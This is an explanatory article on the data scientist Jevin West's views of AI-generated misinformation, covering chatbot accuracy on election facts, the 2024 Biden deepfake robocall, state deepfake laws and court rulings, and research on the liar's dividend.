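# Jevin West on AI-Generated Misinformation, Deepfakes and the 2024 Elections

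## 2023: West's view of generative AI before the campaign

Jevin West is a data scientist at the University of Washington who studies how false and misleading claims spread. In 2023 he was an associate professor in the university's Information School. He had co-founded the Center for an Informed Public (CIP), which tracks rumours and false claims, and had created MisinfoDay, an event where high-school students learn to recognise misinformation. With the biologist Carl Bergstrom he started a course in 2017 on "calling bullshit", and the two followed it with a book, *Calling Bullshit* (2020). They also built Which Face Is Real, a website where visitors see two portraits side by side, one a photograph and the other computer-made, and try to pick the photograph. After chatbots reached the general public at the end of 2022, reporters began asking West what the technology would do to public debate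 and then, as 2024 drew near, to elections. (Darrell M. West of the Brookings Institution, who comments on the same subject, is a different person.)

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video from a prompt. A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording, made or altered with AI, that shows something that did not happen. A cheap fake is misleading media made without AI, by cutting, slowing or mislabelling real footage. Misinformation is false or misleading content, and it becomes disinformation when someone spreads it to deceive. West also uses a term from his course, "bullshit", to mean persuasive content produced without regard for whether it is true. The idea goes back to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished liars, who know the truth and hide it, from bullshitters, who do not care what is true.

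### "B.S.-ers at scale"

In KNKX's *Sorting real from fake*, a public radio interview from May 2023, West said his biggest concern about generative AI models was that "they're basically B.S.-ers at scale". He gave the technical reason in a lecture at Town Hall Seattle that October. According to UW iSchool's *In UW public lecture, Jevin West discusses power and pitfalls*, he said that the large language models behind chatbots are first of all distributions of word forms, and "they are not models of knowledge".

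A language model learns from a very large body of text how likely each word is to come next, given the words before it. It answers a question by repeatedly drawing a word according to those probabilities and adding it to the text. The calculation doesn't include whether a statement is true, so a sentence, true or false, gets a high probability if people have often written something like it. On subjects that many people have written about accurately, the most likely continuation is usually true. On obscure subjects, the output is less reliable but just as fluent, so readers can't tell the difference from the writing.

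Bergstrom and Ogbunu (2023) had made a similar case the month before in *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting*. They objected to the popular term "hallucination" because it suggests a malfunction, when a chatbot that confidently states a falsehood is working normally.

West complained in the same lecture that people anthropomorphise these systems, but a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense is a person who is indifferent to the truth. The word "bullshit" better describes the systems' output, which comes from a process that does not check facts. Even then, it fits a bare language model best. Developers also train chatbots on human ratings of their answers, and many chatbots now retrieve web pages before answering, so their answers do get some checking.

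West asked Galactica, a language model that Meta had trained on scientific writing, to define Brandolini's law, the adage that refuting bullshit takes about ten times the effort of producing it. He wrote about the result in *The Seattle Times*, and in the lecture he marked four errors in the answer. It placed the law in economics, though it is an internet adage about misinformation. It gave the author's first name as Gianni instead of Alberto. It described him as a professor at the University of Padua, but he is a programmer who posted the adage online in January 2013. It also stated the law as "the smaller economic unit, the greater its efficiency", which is unrelated to refuting bullshit.

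The chatbot got the surname and the Italian setting right, but it got the field, first name, university and maxim wrong. These were the kinds of details a reference entry often contains, and the first name was plausible and the university real. West said the chatbot "was bullshitting the bullshit principle". He picked out this answer himself, so it cannot show how often chatbots make such errors, but it shows unusually clearly how they make them. Anyone correcting it would have had to look up four separate facts.

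That asymmetry is why West cares about scale. Under Brandolini's law, refuting a false claim takes about ten times as much effort as producing it. If AI cut the effort of production a hundredfold and checking stayed as slow as before, the ratio would rise to a thousand. But checking may not stay as slow. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested AI-generated "prebunking", which warns people about a false claim before they meet it, either in an article or in conversation with a chatbot. Their pre-registered experiment reached 5,432 registered US voters in the twelve days up to 4 November 2024, and 4,385 in a second wave after the vote. Savat (2026), in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds*, reported that such tools could help counter false narratives as fast as they spread. This only partly challenges Brandolini's ratio, because somebody still has to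 know which falsehood is coming and get the warning to people who did not sign up for a study.

### Chatbots on election facts since 2023

In *Inaccuracies, omissions, and bullshit*, Jang, McGregor and Neill (2026) audited ChatGPT's answers about politics and voting, the subject reporters had kept raising with West three years earlier. They collected the answers less than two weeks before the 2024 election and concluded that ChatGPT largely failed to give users accurate and reliable information. They sorted the harms into inaccuracies, hedging, bullshit and omissions, adopting West's word for only one of the four. Hedging is close to the opposite of the confident invention he described. Their results cover a single model, ChatGPT-4o mini, and the answers were two years old when WAMC's *‘Bull$@#%’* (2026) brought the study to radio listeners on 28 October 2026, six days before the midterms.

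Even in 2024, the problem varied between chatbots. For Proof News' *What's Up With ChatGPT*, reporters asked five chatbots about five known election rumours on 4 and 5 November that year, including a claim that Kentucky's voting machines would not let people select Donald Trump. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, debunked all five rumours. The free version of ChatGPT was the exception and did not debunk them.

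Newer tests have had mixed results. In September and October 2025, the nonprofit States United asked ChatGPT and Google AI voters' questions in six swing states. CyberScoop reported verifiable factual errors, such as wrong candidate lists or bad directions to polling places, in 8.2% of ChatGPT's responses and 6.9% of Google AI's. That is about 23 of 281 responses for ChatGPT and 15 of 216 for Google AI. In follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in 2026, the rate for both fell to zero. Part of that improvement came from Google AI giving lists of links, which leave little room for such errors. According to States United's *AI and Elections*, it began returning these lists in place of written summaries from about 2 February 2026, most noticeably on election questions.

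Other testers found far more errors that autumn. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, described a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides in which leading chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48%. A voter guide is much harder for a chatbot than a single question because it combines many local facts about candidates and ballots, and next-word prediction is weakest on such thinly documented material. On the same day, McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. The report cited a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they searched for information with them.

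The 2023 description still has some force, but as an account of what happens when nothing restrains the mechanism. Developers can restrain it on a given subject, sometimes by having the product stop writing prose about that subject. An error rate alone also does not distinguish guesses from answers copied from outdated web pages, and only the guesses are bullshit in West's sense.

### The harms West expected

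Most of West's 2023 forecasts were about volume. He began the KNKX interview with scams, which he expected to become easier to run. He also said people could flood public comment on federal and state policy with machine-written submissions. Officials invite these comments before they decide on a rule, and the comments are of little use if nobody can tell which ones come from citizens. Fact-checkers and journalists would face the same problem of working out "who's real and who's not". His "nightmare scenario" was an authoritarian government using the technology to fill everything people see with one narrative, shifting opinion more easily than it already can.

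By October West was also discussing video. Kate Starbird, the CIP's director, had told *Wired* that summer that AI made it cheap to customise manipulative content, and West made a similar point in his lecture: "you can target these videos at a degree that you couldn't before". He also thought the targeting could be done very cheaply, and he applied this argument to the election a few months later.

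West gave no numbers or dates for these forecasts, and he conceded that "humans create a lot of garbage, too". In his account, AI changed the speed, scale and cost of producing it. The forecasts therefore depend on whether those factors had been limiting propagandists. A group that already has plenty of false stories but too small an audience gains little from a machine that writes more.

West organised the October lecture around four attitudes to generative AI, asking his audience to be amazed by it, scared of its harms, critical and practical. He compared it to a magic show, which he enjoys even though he knows there is a trick. He said most of his own research time was going into being critical. He thought people should be practical because "the boat sailed on this technology". In his own classes, he let students use AI if they disclosed how, but set more written tests than before. He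 worried that students were becoming "query engineers, not writers" and losing the thinking that writing requires.

KNKX quoted West as saying that very few hands held the technology, and that even well-meaning companies would fail to anticipate some of its effects. He thought there might have been less addiction and misinformation from social media if people had been able to go back and "pump the brakes a little bit". He wanted expert panels and officials who understood the technology, and did not think the public should "let tech companies just take care of it for us". He suggested penalties for flooding, ways to confirm that authors are who they claim to be, and watermarking, which puts a signal into a file to show that AI made it. He hoped these would be enough, but he also feared that the public would become so cynical that it believed nothing. Such cynicism makes possible what scholars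 call the liar's dividend, the benefit a person gains by falsely dismissing real evidence as fake.

### Washington's deepfake law

In May 2023, Governor Jay Inslee signed a Washington State law on election deepfakes. The Center for an Informed Public says that West and the law professor Ryan Calo, both co-founders of the center, advised legislators and edited early versions of the bill. Secretary of State Steve Hobbs had requested the bill, and according to The Columbian's *New law limits synthetic media*, it passed with bipartisan majorities.

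The law is closer to a labelling rule than to the ban Hobbs's office later described in Washington Secretary of State's *Secretary Hobbs warns Washington voters to be alert for deepfakes* (2024). Under the current text, Washington State Legislature's *RCW 29B.35.010*, a candidate whose appearance, speech or actions have been altered in an election advertisement can ask a court to stop publication and can sue the sponsor for damages. The sponsor has a complete defence if the advertisement carries the words "This (image/video/audio) has been manipulated". In a video, the notice must stay on screen throughout, in letters no smaller than the largest other text. In audio, a speaker must read it at the beginning and the end, and every two minutes if the audio is longer than two minutes. The candidate must prove the manipulation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil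 suits. Under a companion section from the Washington State Legislature, broadcasters and other carriers are generally not liable unless they remove the notice or do the manipulation themselves.

The law's definition of "synthetic media" covers "other digital technology" besides AI, so as worded it could include a digitally doctored cheap fake. It does not cover text, so the law, which West had helped to draft, does not apply to the flood of machine-written comments he described in the same month.

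Judges have since ruled against comparable laws in other states. In August 2025 the federal judge John A. Mendez struck down two from California. The first would have required platforms to remove user-flagged deepfakes of candidates, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). The second, AB 2839, allowed anyone who received "materially deceptive" election content to sue. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court, E.D. California, 2025), Mendez agreed that California had a compelling interest in fair elections. But he treated AB 2839 as viewpoint discrimination because it penalised fakes that could hurt a candidate and not those that flattered one. He therefore applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to use the least restrictive means available, and held that California had not done so.

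Hawaii's Act 191 was closer to Washington's model, with a disclaimer that had to run throughout the video in letters as large as any others. Judge Shanlyn Park struck it down on 30 January 2026. In her order, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), she faulted the Act for punishing a mere "risk" of harm and named less restrictive alternatives, including rebuttal and public education. Even the state's expert accepted that media literacy, which West promotes through MisinfoDay, helps people spot political deepfakes.

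In Montana, the dispute was over campaign flyers. A political committee had added pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates, and three of the candidates complained. Judge Susan Watters barred the state that September from enforcing its law against the committee and its treasurer, Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* records that the order protects only those two plaintiffs, so Montana can still enforce the law against everyone else.

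An appeals court declined on procedural grounds to block Minnesota's election deepfake law, so it remains in force for now. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) quotes the court's reasoning that one challenger had labelled his videos as parody, so they were not deepfakes under the statute, and that the other had waited sixteen months to sue. The court did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

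None of these rulings concerns Washington's law, which is narrower than most of the others. Only the candidate depicted can sue, and the remedies are civil. The law requires labels on flattering fakes as well as damaging ones, which weakens any charge of viewpoint discrimination. But the label requirement itself may be harder to defend. According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by the lead plaintiff's lawyers, Mendez found that compulsory disclaimers of this sort would "kill the joke". He also held that California's disclaimer requirement was unduly burdensome, which was enough by itself to make it fail. California has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the parties filed briefs in January and March 2026. That court also hears federal appeals from Washington, so its reading of the First Amendment would bind the federal judges there.

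## Early 2024: his warnings about cheap and convincing fakes

### The Biden robocall

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of Democrats in the state received a recorded phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The voice urged them to "save your vote for the November election", implying that voting in the primary would prevent them from voting in November. Biden had not recorded the message. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script, including Biden's catchphrase "malarkey", and hired a New Orleans magician named Paul Carpenter to produce the audio.

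The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone calls, later obtained their emails. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer sent Carpenter the script at 8:57 on Saturday morning and had two versions of the recording by 10:13. Carpenter used software from ElevenLabs, a company whose product can read any text aloud in a copied voice. He said the job took less than 20 minutes and cost $1, according to the Washington Examiner's *New Orleans magician claims rival Democratic campaign asked him to make fake*. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150.

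To get the recording to voters, Kramer hired a calling company and gave it a list of likely Democratic voters. He also had it display a false number on their phones, which belonged to Kathy Sullivan, a former state party chair. Fortune (2024) reported that Sullivan helped run the campaign to write Biden's name on the ballot. Kramer had looked for her number in campaign-finance filings, and he told investigators that people are more likely to answer a call from their own state. By 7:12 on Sunday evening the company had placed 9,581 calls. Engadget's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for deepfake robocalls* quotes Kramer as saying that the effort cost him $500 and brought $5 million worth of publicity. He said he had wanted to expose the dangers of AI.

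Biden won the primary as a write-in candidate, though that result doesn't reveal how many recipients stayed at home.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the caller ID. This didn't require a deepfake law, and he could have faced the same charge if he had hired a human impersonator. The FCC verified 3,000 of the calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the offence was so serious. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, settled for $1 million. The FCC also confirmed in February 2024 that existing limits on "artificial or prerecorded" voices in phone calls cover AI-cloned ones. In August 2026 the conservative group Club for Growth asked the agency to let political callers use such voices on cellphones without prior consent. The FCC had "zero plans" to act on the request, according to a spokesperson quoted in Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms*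 (2026).

New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. The defence argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it, that the message never used Biden's name, and that Biden was not a declared candidate. The jury acquitted Kramer on every count, as Ramer reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025).

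Kramer did lose a civil case because he failed to appear in court. According to the League of Women Voters, which brought the suit with three voters, the court found that he had violated the Voting Rights Act, as well as a federal law on automated calls and two state laws on political messages. The November 2025 order awarded each voter $7,500 and banned him from similar conduct nationwide. He told reporters that he would not pay, and he has also refused to pay the FCC's fine, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

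### Slovakia and the Seattle panel

Slovakia had a similar case four months earlier. Two days before its parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) reports that tens of thousands of people heard it. Both supposed speakers quickly denied it was real, but Slovak law restricts media coverage of elections just before a vote. Šimečka lost to Robert Fico despite leading in the exit polls, and some commentators wondered whether a deepfake had swung an election for the first time.

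De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, found that explanation too simple. Distrustful Fico supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters, so the polls probably understated his vote. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and more than half already believed false stories about election manipulation, so the recording fit their existing views. They also disputed claims that such fakes hardly matter, because this one spread partly on Telegram, where researchers struggle to measure reach, and because prominent politicians shared it.

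Later in January, West and his colleague Ryan Calo spoke on a panel in Seattle. GeekWire reported that West expected deepfakes to get better and harder to detect, but that he worried most about public trust. Calo described a more elaborate deception, in which someone builds a convincing "universe in the last days leading up to an election" out of many fakes on the same subject. He said that he and West lost sleep over it. The New Hampshire and Slovak fakes were much simpler, each a single recording, but they also came so close to the vote that there was little time for a correction.

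West was encouraged by work on watermarking and other ways to identify fakes. "There is big business in fighting misinformation," he said. David Frockt, a former state senator on the same panel who had tried to pass a law against deepfakes, was gloomier and feared that "almost there's nothing we can do about it."

### The cost argument

In February, West explained why he worried about cheap fakes in KUOW's *'Deepfakes' want to sway your vote. Here’s how to spot them*. He said that checking sources was going to take more time, while a deepfake now takes far less time to make than to correct, which he called "a bad combination." AI thus widens the gap that Brandolini's law describes between the effort of producing misinformation and the effort of refuting it. The robocall is a good example. Carpenter needed less than 20 minutes to make it, whereas Sullivan left a restaurant to deal with the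 calls and spent the rest of that evening and all of the next day correcting the message.

To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose a forger needs 12 minutes to make a fake by hand and a fact-checker needs two hours to refute it. In an eight-hour day, the forger can make 40 fakes, enough to occupy ten fact-checkers. If AI cuts the time per fake to 12 seconds, the forger can make 2,400 a day, enough to occupy 600 fact-checkers.

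Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher and emeritus professor at West's university, drew a much bolder conclusion from the same fall in cost. He told Fortune (2023) that he expected "a tsunami of misinformation", but admitted that he couldn't prove it.

But making a fake is only part of a forger's work. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that the bottleneck is distribution, which AI does not make cheaper. Suppose the invented forger also spends two hours getting each fake in front of people. Each fake then takes 132 minutes by hand and just over 120 with AI, a saving of about 9%. Kramer's spending is consistent with their argument. Of his $500, only $1 went on generating the audio, and even with Carpenter's fee included, most of the money went on other things.

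Kapoor and Narayanan also think that demand limits the influence of falsehoods. They argue that people seek out claims that suit their worldview and resist those that don't, so extra fakes mostly compete for the attention of partisans who already agree with them. The Slovak case supports this argument, but the robocall does so less clearly, because its message wasn't something Biden's supporters wanted to believe. Kramer paid by the call to give them a false account of how voting works that seemed to come from a man they trusted. Washington's secretary of state, Steve Hobbs, told KUOW that he particularly feared fakes of this kind, about how and when to vote.

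They also object that the fakes would have been cheap to make without AI. They estimated that replacing each deceptive election deepfake in their sample with the work of actors, video editors or Photoshop experts would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. Kramer played everyone the same recording, so he could have used a voice impersonator. They doubt that many recipients believed the president was phoning them personally. However, politicians often record messages for automated calls, so to be deceived, a voter only had to believe that Biden had recorded one. One woman who reached Sullivan said she had received a call from President Biden.

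The difference between $1 and $300 hardly matters in a presidential race. It matters more to somebody who wants a different fake for each of a hundred local races, which would cost $100 instead of $30,000. Hobbs expected local races to be targets too. The comparison with an impersonator also applies much less to a cloned voice that answers each voter's questions than to a fixed recording. So Kapoor and Narayanan have the better case when one recording is sent to everybody, while West's argument is strongest when a forger needs many different fakes and already has a way to deliver them.

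Realism may also matter less than West's warning about better fakes implies. Christopher Lucas, a political scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, found that deepfake videos fooled people no more than other forms of disinformation did, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*.

### Cheaper corrections

AI can also speed up the correcting side of West's ratio. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that researchers from Caltech, Washington University and Cambridge ran with 4,293 registered voters in August 2024, separately from the later election-eve prebunking experiment. They assigned each voter one of five rumours: widespread voter fraud, bad voter rolls, hacking, faulty voting machines, or "blue shift", the claim that vote totals changing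 after election day are a sign of cheating. Some voters first read a short article by the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet that warned them about the rumour and rebutted it, while the others read one about remote work. Everyone then read an article promoting the rumour, adapted from the right-wing site Breitbart.

Participants rated their belief in the rumour from 0 to 10. The average rose from 4.89 to 5.32 without the warning and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 with it, a difference of about half a point. The voter-roll article was the most persuasive, raising belief by 1.01 points among people who had read about remote work but by only 0.05 among those who had read the warning. A week later, 82% of the participants answered again, and the overall effect was smaller but still statistically significant. The warning also protected confidence in the national vote count by about 0.19 points, but that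 effect disappeared within a week.

The researchers had refined their instructions to the model on the voter-fraud rumour, editing until the article needed no more changes. They then reused the instructions for the other four rumours without human editing, and found no sign that these articles were less effective. This evidence is limited because the human-reviewed and automatic articles dealt with different rumours, and each rumour was tested on only a fifth of the sample.

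The model saved only writing time, because the researchers supplied it with facts from a federal cybersecurity agency's page on election rumours, which is no longer online. The rumours were also familiar, whereas somebody first had to ask the White House whether the Biden recording was genuine. In the invented example, suppose the fact-checker spends one of the two hours establishing the facts and the other writing them up. If AI reduces the writing time to almost nothing, the ratio falls from 600 to about 300. That's a real gain, but the forger can still produce fakes much faster than the fact-checker can respond to them.

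### Spotting a fake

West also advised KUOW's audience to pause and trust their gut, which he called "probably the most powerful tool we have", and not to share anything that seemed wrong or preposterous. He suggested looking at hair, since a small change to a public figure's usual style can reveal a fake, and checking that teeth, glasses and earrings match on both sides of the face. In a video, the lips should move with the sound, though he warned that this is hard to see on a phone. He also recommended searching for the story to see whether several trusted news sources had checked it.

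The visual tips were always going to become outdated fastest, because flaws such as mismatched earrings come from a particular generation of software and developers try to remove them. KUOW warned at the time that some of the clues were already disappearing, and West had predicted in January that fakes would become harder to detect. An obvious flaw is still a reason for suspicion, but the absence of one does not prove that an image is real. Someone who inspects a good fake and finds no flaw may become more convinced that it is genuine. None of these checks would have helped with the robocall, which was audio only.

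In early research summarised by JD Supra, a legal-news site, people could not reliably detect deepfakes. They were more likely to mistake fakes for real videos than the reverse, and they overestimated their own ability. Neither raising their awareness nor paying them for accuracy helped. The fakes in that research were older and cruder than those voters see now. Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, put spending on AI-generated ads for the 2026 midterms at $137 million and concluded that most voters could not spot the fakes.

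West's advice also covered the content, where a gut reaction can still help. A voter who hears nothing wrong with the voice can find it odd that Biden would tell Democrats not to vote. But gut reactions work badly for claims that people are already inclined to believe, as many Slovaks were inclined to believe claims of vote-rigging.

The advice to check elsewhere has held up best because it doesn't depend on the quality of the fake. Siwei Lyu, who researches deepfake detection, similarly advised in The Markup (2024) that anyone who hears that they cannot vote should stop and look it up, and that anyone who gets a strange call from a relative should hang up and call the relative back. But checking only works if a reliable answer is available in time. In New Hampshire, news organisations were reporting the fake by Monday, the day before the vote. Slovak voters who checked had less to find because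 of the restrictions on coverage.

### Watermarks and provenance data

The technologies that encouraged West, watermarking and provenance data, don't rely on people to spot fakes by eye or ear. A generator watermarks an image or recording by making changes too slight for a person to notice, in a pattern that the developer's software can later recognise. Provenance data is attached to the file, usually with a digital signature, and records which camera or program produced the file and any later edits.

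The attached record is easier to lose than the watermark. Social media platforms commonly compress and re-save uploads, which can strip out the record unless the platform takes care to keep it, and a screenshot doesn't include it. A watermark is part of the picture or sound, so it is more likely to survive both, though heavy editing or passing the file through another AI model can still damage it. Even an intact watermark helps only if somebody runs the right detector and tells the audience, and a forger using an openly released model can often switch the watermarking off. Either signal is therefore useful evidence of where a file came from, but a file with neither may still be fake.

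A phone call is even harder to authenticate, because the listener hears sound but receives no file that could carry provenance data. The closest substitute is the caller ID, which Kramer forged. American phone companies already had a system for preventing this, in which a carrier vouches for the caller's number with a digital signature. Lingo's settlement required the company to apply that system strictly and check its customers more thoroughly. Such signatures, including those on photographs and videos, are only as reliable as the signer's checks.

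Software did help to identify the Biden fake afterwards. Pindrop, a voice-security company, analysed the recording and concluded that ElevenLabs's engine had generated it, but the analysis did not identify the customer. Carpenter came forward on 23 February, a month after the primary, and Kramer admitted responsibility three days later.

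## The 2024 campaign: real evidence dismissed as fake

Better fakes also make genuine recordings easier to dismiss. According to GeekWire, the Seattle panel in January 2024 discussed how people could falsely call something artificial when it was real. West's greatest worry was "lowering levels of trust in our system", and Americans' confidence in their government was already at a historic low. A false denial can persuade even people who have never seen a deepfake and only know that they exist.

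### How the denial works

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron had named this problem the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes* (2018). Once people learn that software can fabricate convincing video and audio, they have a reason to doubt any recording, including a genuine one. A politician caught on tape can use that doubt by calling the recording a deepfake, and more people will believe the denial than if they had never heard of deepfakes. Chesney and Citron noted that the dividend therefore grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about the danger.

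*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as the probability a voter still gives to a genuine recording being fake after it has passed whatever check the voter or the platform applies. In an invented example, a voter thinks that 10 of every 1,000 damaging recordings are fake. Without any check, the voter gives a denial a 1% chance of being true. If news coverage persuades the voter that the figure is 300, the chance rises to 30%, even if the real number of fakes hasn't changed. If a detector then catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine recordings, the voter would expect 60 fakes and 630 genuine recordings to get through, so the chance that a denial of one of these recordings is true falls to about 9%.

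In this model, a politician can no longer plausibly deny a recording that carries signed provenance data. But once most genuine recordings are signed, an unsigned video from a bystander looks suspicious and becomes easier to dismiss.

### The Harris crowd

On 7 August 2024, Kamala Harris and her running mate, Tim Walz, held a rally in a hangar at Detroit's airport. Her campaign said 15,000 people came, and local news organisations reported thousands. Four days later, Donald Trump wrote on Truth Social that "there was nobody at the plane, and she 'A.I.'d' it".

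PolitiFact (2024) traced Trump's claim to blogs linked to Italy and India, which questioned the rally photographs on 8 and 9 August. On 10 August, X users argued that reflections on Harris's plane showed an empty airfield, and the conservative commentator Chuck Callesto accused her campaign of using a "FAKE crowd photo". Trump shared a screenshot of Callesto's post, which had 14.4 million views by the evening of 12 August.

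The claim was easy to disprove because so many people had attended the rally. An NPR reporter had watched the crowd greet Harris, and photographers from Getty Images and the Associated Press had photographed the scene. The campaign said a member of its staff took the disputed photograph. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, ran it through two programs trained to recognise AI-generated images, and neither found any sign of AI. He thought somebody had at most adjusted the brightness and contrast, and perhaps the sharpness.

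The doubters had relied on visual clues similar to those that guides to spotting deepfakes recommend. Joffe-Block (2024) reported in *Why false claims that a picture of a Kamala Harris rally...* that they had pointed to distorted hands. Farid attributed these to a low-resolution copy, and the haloes around people's heads to the lighting in the hangar. As for the reflections, the fact-checking site Snopes, quoted by Media Matters, explained that the roof shaded part of the crowd, making those people harder to see.

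Later that month, an X user made the same accusation about a real photograph of Trump raising his fist after the July attempt to assassinate him. O'Rourke (2024), in *No, this isn't an AI-generated photo of Trump raising his fist...*, explained that he had six fingers only in an altered copy. A viewer who knew that extra fingers are a sign of AI would have correctly judged the copy fake but wrongly concluded that the event was fake too. Some of Trump's supporters also spread AI-made images of a Harris rally to make his accusation look correct, according to the Irish news site The Journal.

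Trump never conceded the point. When a reporter raised it that Wednesday, he replied, "Well I can't say what was there, who was there."

It is much less clear how many people believed him. The view counts include people who laughed at the claim. In a YouGov poll of 5,850 adults on 14 August, reported by the Miami Herald, 38% thought Trump usually drew the bigger crowds and 32% thought Harris did. Among Republicans, 79% said Trump, but someone could give that answer and still accept that the Detroit photograph was real. Mert Bayar, a researcher at West's center, told Joffe-Block that the claim probably appealed to supporters who already believed Democrats had stolen the 2020 election. "It's part of a belief system not trusting the other party," he said. If he was right, those supporters used AI as a new excuse for a distrust they already had, which is a smaller effect than persuading undecided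 voters.

### Testing the liar's dividend

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether false denials help politicians. They ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal over offensive or embarrassing remarks by one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans. Most participants read about the remarks, but in two of the experiments some watched a video instead.

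The researchers then showed some participants an invented reply from the politician. One version stressed uncertainty, saying that "you can't know what's true these days", as the same researchers write in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes, this election year* (2024). Another tried to rally supporters by blaming political opponents. In most of the studies, a control group saw no reply. Everyone then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

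The denials worked against text reports. Averaged across studies, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations, and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21. In the February 2021 study, the share of participants who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Attacking opponents raised support even among people from the other party, by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.28 among fellow partisans.

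Against video, three of the four tests showed no clear gain. The exception was the attack on opponents in November 2022, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues had expected video to hold up better because people readily believe what they see and hear. They also pointed out that the replies differed. A politician answering a text report only had to deny the story, while one answering a video had to make the bigger claim that it was a deepfake. Some of the difference between text and video may therefore come from the wording of the replies.

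It's also uncertain how much of the dividend depends on AI, or even on talk of misinformation. In an October 2021 study of 2,996 people, who all read text reports, the appeal to uncertainty was more effective than an apology by 0.10 standard deviations. But it was more effective than a plain denial by only 0.06, which could have been chance. Politicians were issuing plain denials long before deepfakes existed, so much of the dividend may predate deepfakes, unless the present climate has made plain denials more effective too.

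In the last study, 44% of the control group thought the politician had made the remark, compared with 35% or 36% of those who read a denial. Earlier studies, which used a vaguer question, showed no clear change in belief.

None of the studies found that a denial reduced trust in the media compared with silence. This offers only limited reassurance about West's greatest concern, because participants read one denial by a politician who was no longer in office, and only 23% to 33% of the control groups trusted the media. West was also talking about trust in "our system", and the researchers did not ask about government or elections.

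### Whether video still holds up

Deepfakes had become more familiar by the time of the November 2022 exception. The share of participants who had never heard of them fell from 22% in February 2021 to 8%. But the later study also took place just after the midterm elections and recruited people through a different survey company, so the researchers couldn't tell what had caused the change.

In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) suspected that the American participants had resisted the denials partly because they already knew some of the clips. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine video of one of two American state politicians slurring through a speech. They asked participants to imagine finding it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement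 in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, participants rated the two politicians 4.39 and 4.07 when they falsely called the video a deepfake, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised.

This was a far bigger gain over an apology than the American study had found for text. But admitting to being drunk at work reflects directly on a person's ability to lead, so part of the difference is the harm done by confessing. In the researchers' analysis, only 0.20 of the 1.22-point advantage came from a stronger belief that the video was fake. They also had no group that saw the politician stay silent, the comparison in which denials had mostly failed against video.

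Their figures for the apology group are more troubling. Participants rated whether a video was technically manipulated on a scale from 1 (no) to 7 (yes), with 4 meaning undecided. One of the videos averaged 4.09 even after the politician had apologised for it. The researchers had defined deepfakes just before asking, and that alone may have been enough to raise suspicion.

In other tests, people doubted real material without any denial to prompt them. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, found that participants mistook a quarter of real videos for deepfakes and caught only half of the actual deepfakes. One detection algorithm labeled 86% of the real videos fake, so a politician could probably find technical support for a false denial. With still images, Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found that 165 people separated difficult real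 photographs from AI-generated ones with 54% accuracy, barely better than guessing.

Participants in such tests know that some of the material is fake, and people scrolling through their phones are probably less suspicious. But once a politician has called a video a deepfake, its audience has much the same reason for suspicion as the participants. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), on Sudan, describes people rejecting truthful material because they take it for AI, even without a politician's prompting. Video is still more convincing than text, but it offers less protection against a false denial than the 2021 results suggested.

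### The right amount of scepticism

In his May 2023 interview with KNKX, West said people needed "just the right amount of skepticism". He asked how much that was but did not have an answer, calling it "the challenging part".

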